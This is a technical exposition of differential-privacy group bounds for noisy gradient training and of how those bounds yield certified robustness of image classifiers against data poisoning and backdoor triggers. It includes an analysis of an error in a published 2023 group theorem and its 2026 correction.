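An attacker may also delete records, or change them, which counts as deleting and adding. Suppose D′ lacks r₋ of the records in D and contains r₊ new ones. The dominating pair for one step is then

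- for D, P = Σ C(r₋, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(r₋−i) · N(i, σ²), summed over i = 0, …, r₋
- for D′, Q = Σ C(r₊, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(r₊−j) · N(−j, σ²), summed over j = 0, …, r₊.

The mixtures lie on opposite sides of zero because the two datasets are easiest to tell apart when the removed records all shift the sum in one direction and the new records all shift it in the opposite direction. The sum for a batch with i removed records can then differ by i + j units from the sum for a batch with j new ones.

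Schuchardt and colleagues proved this in three steps:

1. Sort the possible batches by how many removed or added records they contain.
2. Pair up the batches of different kinds so that they differ as little as possible. The proof draws the shared records once, then adds members of the group in random order, so a batch with two members and a batch with five differ by exactly three records.
3. Replace the actual gradients by the worst ones that these differences allow.

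The first step matters because mixing distributions hides information. An analysis that compares the batches one by one leaves out that protection, and it can give a worse bound than older methods even with the best possible pairing.

The pair is tight because some datasets attain it. This happens when every shared record has a zero gradient, each removed record has a gradient of +C in one fixed direction, and each new record has a gradient of −C in that direction. The noisy sums then have exactly the distributions P and Q along that direction at every step. As in the single-record case, a better bound would need assumptions about the data or the loss function.

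Tightness also assumes that an observer sees the model after every step. For linear losses, releasing only the final model reveals much less. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* reports that, with σ = 1 and a sampling rate of 1/128, the ε for a single record falls from 0.806 to 0.291 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Ganesh conjectures that for general non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the improvement is marginal and may be zero.

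While rq is small, the cost at order 2 for a mixed change is close to

q² · [(r₊² + r₋²)(e^(1/σ²) − 1) + 2r₊r₋(1 − e^(−1/σ²))].

In the running example, changing four images gives a privacy loss of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per step, slightly less than adding eight. When σ is large, the two losses are almost equal, and only the total number of additions and removals matters. When σ is small, a mix of additions and removals can reveal noticeably less than the same number of additions alone.

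Handling the combinations separately is also better than merging them into one guarantee. Taking the largest δ at each ε over all combinations, then converting the result into a trade-off function, can produce a curve that lies below the curve of every combination. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* illustrates this for 100 changes with the running example's sampling rate but very little noise, σ = 0.05. With the combinations kept separate, a proof against r additions or removals has to check r + 1 cases.

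### How much the joint analysis saves

Ganesh compared the binomial mixture with the chain for 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10, with q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. With the mixture, ε grew almost in proportion to the group size, even for groups of 50, while with the chain it grew exponentially. For σ = 1 and groups of nine or more, TensorFlow Privacy's implementation of the chain returned an infinite ε.

That infinity is a numerical failure, but the chain makes such failures more likely. For a group of nine with an ε of 45, the chain needs a one-record δ of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, far below what ordinary accounting software can compute reliably. The mixture works directly at the δ the user wants, and Google's privacy library now supports it.

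Schuchardt and colleagues find that the benefit of the joint analysis depends strongly on the settings. For one step with σ = 2 and q = 0.2, the joint analysis is much better than the chain. For σ = 5 and q = 0.001, the two give almost the same results, both for a single step and under Rényi accounting over many steps.

Their results from tracking the full privacy-loss distribution look much less favourable to the chain. With σ = 5, q = 0.001 and a budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for a group of 16, they report that the chain allows fewer than 100 steps and the joint analysis more than 1,000. They also trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits with σ = 0.6, q = 64/55,000 and a budget of ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for groups of two. By their accounting, the chain used up this budget in fewer than 200 steps, when validation accuracy was 79.6%. The joint analysis allowed all eight epochs (6,880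 steps), and validation accuracy rose to 91.2%.

The chain rule does not seem to require such early stops. In the MNIST run, the sharper Rényi conversion gives one record an ε of 4 with a δ below 2 × 10⁻⁸ after 200 steps. For two records, the chain rule turns this into an ε of 8 with a δ below 10⁻⁶, well within the budget. In the first example, the Markov conversion gives one record a δ below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at ε = 0.125 after 1,000 steps. For the group of 16, the chain rule turns this into a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at ε = 2. The reported gaps may therefore come more from how the software handled very small probabilities than from the chain rule.

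The joint analysis is still never worse, and it is clearly better when the group is large or the noise is low. When the group is small and the noise is high, as with eight images in the running example, using the chain carefully gives nearly the same result.

### A closed form for several kinds of noise

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, looked for a formula that works for any kind of noise. If k records in the batch cost τ(k) at order α without sampling, then r records cost at most

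1/(α − 1) · ln Σ C(r, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(r−k) · e^((α−1)τ(k)), summed over k = 0, …, r,

with sampling. For Gaussian noise, τ(k) is αk²/(2σ²).

The formula needs only the cost without sampling, so it is easy to apply to other mechanisms. The paper covers three besides the Gaussian:

- Laplace noise in many dimensions. Earlier Rényi analyses added up a cost for every coordinate. Jiang and colleagues show that the worst case puts the whole change into a single coordinate.
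- Skellam noise, which takes whole-number values and therefore suits cryptographic protocols that cannot handle fractions.
- Randomized response, where all that matters is whether the batch contains any member of the group.

This simple proof gives a looser bound because it replaces the α-th power of an average with the average of the α-th powers, which discards the cancellation that made the one-record divergence scale with q². To leading order, the closed form for Gaussian noise scales with the average of k², which is rq(1 − q) + r²q², while the divergence for the exact mixture scales with the square of the average k, which is r²q². The two nearly agree when a typical batch contains many members of the group, but the first is far larger when most batches contain none.

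The running example is in the second situation. With eight images, rq is only 0.02, and the closed form gives 2.5 × 10⁻³ per step at order 2. That is 50 times the exact value and about 15 times the result of Mironov's rule. The group would need about 390 images for the average batch to contain one of them.

Jiang and colleagues show that their bound exceeds a lower bound by at most an amount of order rqα, if the noise grows in proportion to r. They call this asymptotically tight, but it is a weaker property than the tightness of the dominating pair. With eight images (r = 8) and α = 2, rqα is 0.04, which is more than 800 times the exact Rényi divergence.

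In their introduction, Jiang and colleagues say that their new bound reduces noise by a factor of about r^0.58 compared with existing methods, but they prove this factor for the bound on the Rényi divergence, not for the standard deviation of the noise. Their theorem compares their formula with Mironov's rule, assuming that σ grows in proportion to r and that rq is above 1. The exponent is log₂ 1.5 because Mironov's rule overstates the divergence by a factor of 1.5 each time r doubles. Since the divergence is roughly proportional to 1/σ², the variance of the noise also falls by a factor of about r^0.58, but the standard deviation falls only by about r^0.29. For 64 records, the divergence bound falls by a factor of about 11 and the standard deviation by about 3.4. According to a footnote in the paper, the guaranteed reduction in the divergence bound is half as large.

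The saving also depends on the baseline. The generic chain with the original coefficients, instead of the rounded factor of 3, is within one-sixth of r² times the one-record cost at order 2, and closer at higher orders. That leaves no factor of r^0.58 to save, as long as the starting order stays below the jump. The exponent comes from rounding. Jiang and colleagues instead attribute the generic method's loss to ignoring the randomness of sampling, but the one-record cost already includes that randomness.

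The paper's numerical comparison fixes the order at 4 and the total privacy loss at 1 (equivalent to ε = 4.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵), and varies the group size r from 16 to 256. The paper reports that the noise falls by more than a factor of ten in several settings. At r = 256, r^0.58 is about 26 and r^0.29 is about 5, so the theorem accounts for a tenfold reduction in the variance but not in the standard deviation. The generic rule may need additional noise in these tests because it has to start from order 4 × 256 = 1,024.

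Jiang and colleagues also trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using image features from a fixed transformation. The budget was ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the whole group. For groups of up to 16 records, their bound and Mironov's rule led to similar accuracy in most tests. For groups of 32 or more, the models trained with their bound were consistently more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the neural network trained with Mironov's rule fell to about 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes. A baseline without the rounding would probably have narrowed these gaps.

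Their lower bounds support the more general conclusion that, for a fixed level of protection, the noise has to grow in proportion to the size of the group, whichever analysis is used. Better accounting can remove unnecessary noise, but protecting 64 records will still require far more noise than protecting one.

### Other ways of drawing the batches

The binomial count assumes that records are drawn independently. With fixed-size batches, each added record can move the sum twice as far, as in the one-record case. The number of group members in the batch then follows a hypergeometric distribution, which differs slightly from the binomial because the program draws without replacement. Ganesh proves a bound for this case with a shift of 2k instead of k. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, fixed-size batches of 500 with doubled noise gave almost the same ε as independent sampling at every group size.

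When batches are formed by shuffling the data, the effect of changing r records grows with about the square root of r, whereas the generic rule would make it grow in proportion to r. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues) assumes an observer who knows how many of the r records each batch contains. In one pass over the data, the records usually land in r different batches, so each shifts a separate noisy sum. The total shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, which is about √(rE)/σ over E passes.

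The shift grows more slowly here, but it starts much higher. With eight passes and σ = 3, the formula gives a shift of 0.94 standard deviations for one image and 2.7 for eight. With independent sampling, where the observer does not know which batches contain the group, the shifts are 0.049 and 0.39. The two formulas give about the same shift only when rq is close to 1, at roughly 390 images, where both shifts are near 19 and neither method protects the group.

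## Was the 2023 group bound for this mechanism correct?

The binomial mixture needs a separate calculation for each group size. A year before the mixture appeared, *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) gave a shortcut that reuses the one-record formula, and used it to certify classifiers against poisoned data. The shortcut is false because, for every group size of two or more, some datasets produce a larger Rényi divergence than it allows. The error ranges from tiny to enormous, depending on the Rényi order.

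### A one-line rule for groups

Their Theorem 8 starts from the cost of one step at order α for a single record, with sampling rate q and noise multiplier σ. For datasets that differ in up to r records, it keeps α and σ and replaces q by

q′ = 1 − (1 − q)^r,

which is the chance that a batch contains at least one of the r records. For ten images in the running example, the sampling rate rises from 0.00256 to 0.0253.

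The rule is attractive because anyone with a one-record accountant can use it by changing a single setting. It works for any r, not only powers of two, and doesn't need a bound at a higher order. Its bounds also seem much tighter than those from Mironov's generic rule. For eight images at order 2, it gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ per step, compared with 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ from the generic rule. For 64 images, it gives 0.0027, compared with about 800.

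Its growth looks right too. For small groups q′ is close to rq, so the bound grows as r², like the exact divergence.

### Where the proof fails

Quasi-convexity reduces the problem to one fixed batch of other records, as in the one-record argument of Mironov and colleagues. The noisy sum is then a mixture over the possible subsets V of the r new records. The proof rotates the axes so that the shift caused by V lies along the first axis, and assumes that this shift has length at most 1. The components for all the nonempty subsets then merge into one Gaussian with weight q′ and centre 1. This gives the same pair of distributions as the one-record case, with q′ as the new sampling rate.

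The problem is that a subset of k records can shift the sum by k units. A supporting theorem in the appendix of Liu and colleagues explicitly assumes that the function changes by at most 1 between any two datasets that differ in up to r examples. But Theorem 8 applies this result to a mechanism whose sensitivity is 1 for a single example. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* identified the mismatch in 2026.

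The supporting theorem is useful where its assumption holds. If a program clipped the combined gradient of all of one author's records to length C, those records together could shift the sum by at most one unit, and replacing q by q′ would be correct. A program cannot do this for poisoned records because it cannot identify them.

The error is easiest to see without sampling. Let q = 1, and suppose that each of the r new records has a clipped gradient of length C in the same direction, while all other gradients are zero. Along that direction, the noisy sum has distribution N(0, σ²) without the group and N(r, σ²) with it. The Rényi divergence is

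αr²/(2σ²).

But q′ is 1 for every r, so the bound in Theorem 8 is α/(2σ²), which is too small by a factor of r². With σ = 3 and ten records, the bound at order 2 is only 0.11, while the true value is 11.1.

The error remains under sampling. Whenever a batch contains two or more members of the group, the worst-case shift is at least 2, but the theorem uses 1. Since q′ never exceeds 1, the theorem also implies that the privacy loss from one step is at most α/(2σ²), even if an attacker plants a million images.

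### The correction

The 2026 paper repairs the theorem by replacing σ with σ/r as well as q with q′. This treats the group as a single record that enters the batch with probability q′ and shifts the sum by r.

The printed proof bounds the length of each shift by r and then appeals to rotation, as the 2023 proof did. That step is incomplete, because one rotation cannot line up the shifts of all the subsets. A second use of quasi-convexity fills the gap:

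1. Let v be the shift caused by a nonempty subset V. For each such subset, form the mixture (1 − q′) · N(0, σ²I) + q′ · N(v, σ²I).
2. Average these mixtures, weighting each subset by its probability given that the batch contains at least one member of the group. The result is exactly the distribution of the noisy sum with the group, for a fixed batch of other records and with their sum subtracted.
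3. By quasi-convexity, the divergence from N(0, σ²I) is at most the largest one that any single subset gives.
4. A single subset has only one shift vector, which we can rotate onto an axis. Its length is at most r, and a shift of r under noise σ is equivalent to a shift of 1 under noise σ/r.

The corrected bound is therefore valid when an attacker only adds records, and the same argument in reverse covers removals. The theorem is stated for any mixture of the two, but its proof assumes that S′ contains all of S plus r new records, so it does not cover an attacker who modifies images. The corrected bound is still large enough in the running example, where modifying four images gives a divergence of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per step at order 2 and the bound for the corresponding eight changes is 0.41. The proof for the previous section's binomial pair for mixed changes covers modifications in general.

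The third step also makes the correction so loose, because it treats every batch that contains any member of the group as if it contained all of them. With ten images, about 2.5% of batches contain at least one, and almost 99% of those contain exactly one. The chance that a given batch contains all ten is about 10⁻²⁶. The correction counts each batch with one image as a shift of 10, or 3.3 standard deviations of the noise, when the actual shift is at most a third of a standard deviation.

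### The bounds side by side

The figures below come from applying each formula to one step of the running example at order 2. Neither paper gives them. The binomial mixture is the exact worst case for added records.

| Images r | Theorem 8 | Binomial mixture | 2026 correction | Mironov's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.70 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.70 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.70 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.70 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 3.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
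| 8 | 4.84 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.41 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 7.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.0079 | about 1,100 | about 18,000 |

Theorem 8 is below the exact value in every row after the first, but only by 2.5% for ten images. For 100 images it is about 25% too low. At low orders and with large σ, the exact divergence is larger than the theorem's by a factor of roughly

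(rq/q′)².

This factor compares the average number of group members in a batch with the chance that the batch contains any. It is 1.1 when rq is 0.1, about 1.35 when rq is 0.3 and 2.5 when rq is 1. The largest radius that Liu and colleagues report on MNIST is 147 images with batches of 128, which gives an rq of about 0.31.

The correction is much further from the exact value. It is already worse than Mironov's rule for two images, and for eight it is about 2,400 times larger. For 100 images it reflects almost none of the benefit of sampling, since the value without sampling would be 1,111. Over the run of 3,125 steps, its total at order 2 is 0.32 for three images and 7.6 for five, while the exact totals are about 0.02 and 0.06.

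The corrected bound is large even at low orders. As α approaches 1, where Rényi divergence is smallest, it is still about 0.05 per step for ten images, or 160 for the run. We learn little about how well Rényi accounting can do by comparing a new method with this bound, because an accountant could use the binomial mixture at each order and get a far smaller value.

### Higher orders

Despite the close agreement at order 2, a small rq is not enough to make the theorem a safe approximation, because the order also matters. The next table is for ten images, with rq = 0.0256.

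| Order α | Theorem 8 | Binomial mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 3.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 11 | 4.26 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.37 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 12 | 4.66 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 |
| 32 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 116 |

Between orders 11 and 12, the error grows from under 3% to a factor of about 3,400. This is the jump described in the previous section, and it occurs when (α − 1)r passes about 107. Theorem 8 does not capture it because its formula treats a batch containing all ten images as a shift of 1 instead of 10, and the formula's own jump occurs only at about order 66.

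The effect on the final guarantee depends on the order, which an accountant chooses automatically. For the full eight epochs at δ = 10⁻⁵, the Markov conversion applied to Theorem 8 selects order 11 and gives an ε of 2.48 for ten images. The binomial mixture gives 2.52, so relying on the theorem does little harm here, although order 11 is just below the jump.

Shorter runs favour higher orders because they accumulate less Rényi divergence. After one epoch (391 steps), an accountant using the theorem selects order 27 and reports an ε of 0.87. At that order, the theorem gives a divergence of 0.0011 per step, but the exact value is about 88. With the binomial mixture, the lowest ε from the same conversion is about 1.3.

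The reported ε of 0.87 happens to be a valid bound, but the theorem does not prove it. Calculating ε from the distribution of the privacy loss instead of its moments gives a value between 0.6 and 0.7, using a Gaussian approximation with an allowance for the heavier tail. The reported value is still valid because the slack in Markov's inequality is larger than the effect of the theorem's error in this case. Other numbers derived from the false divergence bound may also be correct, but each one needs a new calculation.

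The binomial mixture bound makes both versions of the theorem unnecessary. It is never larger than the corrected bound for added or removed records, has a complete proof, and takes little more computation than the one-record formula.

### What else depends on the theorem

The original authors seem not to have published an erratum or replied publicly. The March 2024 version of their paper still contains Theorem 8 and its proof, and the AAAI conference page for the paper by Liu and colleagues showed no correction in September 2024.

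The same group extended the approach to offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act from logs of earlier behaviour. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) train with the sampled Gaussian mechanism and take their definition of a guarantee for r changes partly from the 2023 paper. They report a guarantee that performance falls by no more than 50% when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned.

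If the bound for r changes comes from Theorem 8, it needs checking more urgently than the image experiments. With 7% of the records poisoned, rq is 7% of the expected batch size, or about nine poisoned records for an expected batch of 128. The theorem would then bound their combined effect as if there were only one, and the factor (rq/q′)² would be about 80.

Certificates based on Mironov's generic rule do not have this problem. An appendix to *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) misstates that rule, giving the bound for groups of size k where Mironov gives it for groups of size 2^k. Since k is always smaller than 2^k, the error only makes the guarantee weaker than it could be.

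## Why does a privacy guarantee also limit poisoned records?

As with one planted record, the guarantee limits how often an attacker can get the model they want, such as one that calls a particular photograph a truck. With group privacy, the argument covers r records and has three steps:

1. The attacker adds or removes at most r records, so the clean dataset D and the poisoned dataset D′ differ in at most r records, whatever those records contain.
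2. Group privacy bounds how much the distribution of trained models can differ between D and D′.
3. Labelling a photograph with the finished model is post-processing, and so is any other later use of it. The bound on the models therefore covers every later result.

If a bad outcome is rare after training on D, its probability after training on D′ is therefore also limited. Mironov describes a "bad outcomes" guarantee of this kind for a person deciding whether to contribute a record. The poisoning argument applies the same guarantee to an attacker's records.

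The third step fails if someone uses the training data again. For example, a company loses the bound if it trains a model privately on scraped images and then fine-tunes it on the same images in the ordinary way. An altered image still counts as two changes, so a bound for r = 10 covers ten planted images but only five altered ones.

In the running example, one image has about the effect of a Gaussian shift of μ = 0.049, by a formula from Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved the rule that r records shift it by at most rμ. An event with probability a on clean data then has a probability of at most

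Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + rμ)

on poisoned data. The sampled mechanism is only approximately Gaussian, but for groups of up to 50 images the binomial mixture gives a shift within about 1% of rμ.

| Probability on clean data | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 30 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.47% | 5.3% | 26% |
| 3% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 34% | 72% |
| 30% | 32% | 49% | 83% | 97% |

The probability of a rare event can grow by a larger factor than that of a common one. Ten poisoned images can make a one-in-a-thousand event nearly five times as likely, and a one-in-a-million event about ten times as likely. Mironov notes the same dependence for Rényi guarantees and considers it a drawback, because one has to estimate the clean probability before judging the risk.

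For rare events, the whole curve can improve on a single (ε, δ) pair by much more than it does in the running example. Bu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to 97% accuracy with μ = 1.13, which corresponds to ε = 5.07 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the pair alone guarantees only that one record can't raise that probability above 16%, while the Gaussian curve for the same model lowers the limit to 2.5%.

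### A bound on the attacker's average success

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, applied the argument to averages. They give each trained model θ a cost C(θ), which is low when the attacker gets what they want. The attacker tries to minimize J(D′), the expected cost over the randomness of training. If training satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, then for any r changes,

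- J(D′) ≥ e^(−rε) · J(D) if the cost is never negative
- J(D′) ≥ e^(rε) · J(D) if the cost is never positive.

In the first case, the attacker wants the model to be close to some target, and the cost is the model's distance from that target. In the second, the attacker wants to do damage, and the cost is minus the victim's loss. In this second case, r poisoned records can multiply the victim's expected loss by at most e^(rε).

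The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative cost C equals the area under the curve of Pr[C > a] plotted against a. Under the privacy guarantee, changing one record can lower the probability of any event, including C > a, by a factor of at most e^ε. The area, and therefore the average cost, can shrink by at most the same factor. Changing r records can shrink it by a factor of at most e^(rε).

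Turned around, the theorem gives a minimum number of records. An attacker who wants to cut the cost to 1/τ of its clean value, or to multiply the victim's loss by τ, needs at least

r ≥ ln(τ)/ε

records. This many records may not be enough, since the theorem does not construct an attack.

DP-SGD has a positive δ, and for that case Ma and colleagues assume that the cost never exceeds some value C̄ in size. The bound for non-negative costs becomes

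J(D′) ≥ e^(−rε) · (J(D) + c) − c, with c = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1),

or zero if that is larger. In the running example c is about 0.00006 · C̄, which hardly matters for small groups. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of some set of photographs wrong on average. With ε = 0.158, an attacker needs at least 5 planted images to double that error rate. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the Gaussian curve applies to it in the same way as to a probability, and the curve raises the minimum to 9.

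The correction matters more for large groups. Suppose an attacker wants the model to call the photograph a truck, which a model trained on clean data has a 97% chance of *not* doing. With 62 or more poisoned images, the theorem no longer rules out certain success for the attacker. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the weaker protection that a positive δ gives. For DP-SGD, most of the weakness comes from using a single (ε, δ) pair, because the Gaussian curve still gives the attack at least a 12% chance of failing.

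### From a probability to a fixed prediction

These bounds limit how often training produces a model that mislabels a given photograph. If 90% of models trained on clean data label it correctly, at least 79% still do with ten poisoned images in the training data. Someone who trains only one model may still get one that mislabels it.

The label becomes predictable if it depends on the whole distribution of models. The operator trains many models on the same data with fresh randomness, and each one classifies the photograph. The prediction is the class that a newly trained model is most likely to assign, estimated from these classifications. Poisoning can change the prediction only by shifting enough probability to another class to make that class the most likely.

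A pointwise certificate is a proof that this prediction stays the same under any poisoning of up to r records, and the largest r for which the proof works is the certified radius. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) presents such certificates as an extension of randomized smoothing, a technique that adds noise to a classifier's input and takes a majority vote. The paper treats the whole training procedure as part of the function being smoothed, so the input includes the training set. It adds noise to the training labels, which protects against an attacker who flips labels. With DP-SGD, the random batches and gradient noise provide the randomness instead, and the attacker may add or remove whole records.

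To prove a certificate, we need a lower bound p₁ on the winning class's share of the votes and an upper bound p₂ on every other class's share, both for the current dataset. We then calculate how low p₁ could fall and how high p₂ could rise after r changes to that dataset.

Liu and colleagues do this with Rényi divergence. Let P and Q be the distributions of models for two datasets that differ in up to r records, and let ρ be a bound on their divergence at order α. For any event A,

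P(A) ≤ (e^ρ · Q(A))^((α−1)/α).

This follows from Hölder's inequality, which bounds the integral of a product by separate integrals of its factors. We can write P(z) as the product of P(z)/Q(z)^((α−1)/α) and Q(z)^((α−1)/α), then integrate over A. The Rényi divergence bounds the integral for the first factor, and the integral for the second gives a power of Q(A).

The inequality holds in both directions, so after r changes the winner's share is at least e^(−ρ) · p₁^(α/(α−1)), and any other class's share is at most (e^ρ · p₂)^((α−1)/α). The prediction is safe if the lower bound is larger than the upper bound. The two bounds can use different orders α, each with its own ρ. This step is valid for any correct ρ, including one from the binomial mixture, so the error in the 2023 group theorem does not affect it.

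### The tighter condition from privacy profiles

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* replaces the Rényi bound with the privacy profile, the smallest valid δ for each ε. If δ(ε) is the profile for r changes, the definition of differential privacy says that

p₁ ≤ e^ε · (winner's share after poisoning) + δ(ε).

Rearranged, this gives a lower bound of e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) on the new share. The bound is valid for every ε, so the analyst can pick the best one. The same reasoning applies to the event that a model votes for anything except the runner-up, which has a probability of at least 1 − p₂ on the dataset in hand. The prediction is therefore safe if

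max over ε of [e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε))] + max over ε of [e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε))] > 1.

The first term is the least the winner can keep. The second is one minus the most the runner-up can reach.

Suppose the winning class in the running example has at least 90% of the votes and every other class has at most 5%. The table compares three ways of bounding the shares. The last two rows use the Gaussian approximation for groups.

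| Bound used for the group | Winner keeps at least, r = 10 | Runner-up reaches at most, r = 10 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, ε = 0.158 and δ = 10⁻⁵, chained r times | 0.19 | 0.24 | 9 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.64 | 0.15 | 20 |
| Privacy profile | 0.79 | 0.12 | 29 |

All three rows describe the same training runs and votes. With the profile, certification first fails at r = 30, because the winner could fall to 42% and the runner-up could rise to 43%.

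Part of the Rényi condition's loss is easy to recover by putting an upper bound on the chance that a model votes for a class other than the winner, instead of a lower bound on the winner's share. With ten poisoned images, that chance can rise from 10% to at most 25%, so the winner's share is at least 75%, compared with 64% under the original bound. This raises the certified radius from 20 to 22. The rest of the loss comes from Hölder's inequality and from the information about the mechanism that Rényi divergences leave out.

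The profile condition uses negative values of ε. For the winner's share at r = 10, the best choice is ε = −0.51, with δ = 0.43. This pair gives the tightest bound on an event that is already likely. When additions and removals have the same profile, it is equivalent to an ordinary bound with ε = 0.51 on how much the other votes' 10% share can grow.

### Checking additions and removals separately

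The 2026 paper checks the condition for each split of the r changes into additions and removals, and certifies the prediction only if every split passes. As with the group bounds, merging the splits into one profile would weaken the result, because the δ at each ε would have to be large enough for the worst split and the analyst would have to use one ε for all of them. Checking the splits separately lets the analyst choose the best ε for each.

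The difference is easy to calculate when there is almost no noise. Take one training step with the running example's sampling rate but σ = 0.05, as in the paper's illustration, and let the attacker make 100 changes. The batch contains at least one of 100 given images with probability 22.6%. With so little noise, the sum then shows clearly that one of them was there. Starting from a vote share of 90%:

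- If the attacker adds 100 images, the share can fall to 0.774 × 90%, or 70%. The best ε for proving this is 0.26.
- If the attacker removes 100 images, the share can fall only to 87%, and the best ε is −0.26.
- Mixed changes give values in between.

Separate checks therefore guarantee 70%. The merged profile guarantees at most 67%, at ε = 0. No attacker could push the share that low, because the merged profile combines the worst features of adding and of removing the same number of images. At σ = 3, additions and removals have nearly the same effect, so checking them separately barely improves the guarantee in the running example.

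With the split profiles, the certificate is as strong as the vote shares and training settings alone allow. Some pair of datasets attains each profile, and some way of turning models into votes would bring the shares down to the calculated values.

### How many models the vote needs

The operator never sees the exact vote shares p₁ and p₂, only the votes of the models they trained, so they use confidence limits instead. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability. Liu and colleagues use a failure probability of 0.001 for each prediction.

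This limits the radius even when every model agrees. If all 1,000 models vote for the same class, the operator can be 99.9% confident that its true share is at least 0.001^(1/1,000), or 99.3%. In the running example, that share supports a radius of about 50. With 10,000 unanimous models, the radius would rise only to about 65, because each further increase in the minimum share takes many more votes.

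Liu and colleagues also consider averaging the models' class probabilities instead of counting one vote per model. The certificate works the same way, because Ma and colleagues' proof about averages extends the bound from events to any score between 0 and 1.

### What if only one model is deployed?

Most operators train once and deploy the result. They get the bounds in the first table, but no certificate for the particular model they deploy.

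The bounds assume that the attacker chooses the poisoned records before the program makes its random draws. In Ma and colleagues' analysis, the attacker knows the training set, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise values. The bounds would not protect against someone who could predict the random number generator's output, because that person could simulate the run with many candidate poisoned records and insert the ones that work.

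Repeated training gives the attacker more chances. Suppose that 0.1% of training runs on clean data produce a model with some hidden flaw. If an operator retrains every week for a year on clean data, the chance that at least one of the 52 models has the flaw is 5%. With ten poisoned images in the data each time, that chance could reach 22%.

A vote avoids depending on one draw, but every prediction requires running hundreds of models. An operator cannot avoid this computation by certifying a prediction with the vote and then deploying just one model, because with the vote shares above and ten poisoned images, up to 21% of the models could disagree with the certified label.

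### What if the clean data are already a problem?

The bound limits how much poisoning can change an outcome, so it doesn't reduce harm that is likely anyway. If 30% of models trained on clean data make some dangerous mistake, a perfect guarantee would keep the figure at 30%. A certified prediction can also be wrong, though Rosenfeld points out that the classifier would then have been wrong without the attack too. A user may still want the certificate for a loan or parole decision, because it shows that nobody forced the outcome by tampering with a limited number of records.

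The attacker may have changed the dataset before the operator computes the certificate, in which case the operator never sees the clean version. However, the relation between the two datasets is symmetric. If the attacker made at most r changes, the clean dataset is within r changes of the poisoned one. A certificate with radius r on the poisoned dataset therefore proves that training on the clean dataset would have given the same prediction. Going from the poisoned dataset to the clean one means removing the records the attacker added, and the separate checks cover removals.

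The operator still has to judge how many records an attacker could have planted. If that number is 500 and the certified radius is 29, the certificate does not cover the attack. The bounds on a single model are harder to use once the data has been poisoned, because they depend on the probability of the bad outcome when training on clean data. An operator who has only poisoned data cannot measure that probability directly.

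### Backdoors change the test input too

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training images that contain a trigger, such as a small sticker, and later shows the model a photograph with the same trigger. The poisoning certificate covers only the planted images. An operator can compute it for the photograph with the sticker, and so prove that clean training would have led to the same label. But a model trained on clean data can also misread a slightly altered photograph, in which case the operator would be certifying a wrong label.

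A joint certificate starts from the unaltered photograph and allows for changes to both the training data and the photograph. It also needs randomness at prediction time, so each model in the vote receives the photograph with fresh Gaussian noise added to its pixels. If the attacker can move the photograph by at most a distance d and the noise has standard deviation s, the distribution of noisy photographs shifts by at most d/s standard deviations. The test photograph takes the place of the dataset in the poisoning argument.

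The program draws the training noise and the pixel noise independently, so the two guarantees compose like two steps of training. For Gaussian guarantees, the combined shift is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√((rμ)² + (d/s)²).

The two shifts combine like perpendicular movements, so the total is smaller than their sum. In the running example, with vote shares of at least 90% and at most 5%, a certificate holds as long as the total shift is below 1.46. If the attacker can also move the photograph by one standard deviation of the pixel noise, the certified radius for poisoned images falls from 29 to 21. Applying the two bounds one after the other would add the shifts and leave a radius of only 9. However, the vote shares must come from noisy photographs, and the noise usually lowers the models' confidence.

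The Gaussian formula is only an approximation for DP-SGD, so the 2026 paper combines the two parts numerically. It convolves their privacy-loss distributions, as a privacy accountant does for training steps. The paper works with privacy profiles mainly because there is no general way to calculate the corresponding operation on trade-off functions.

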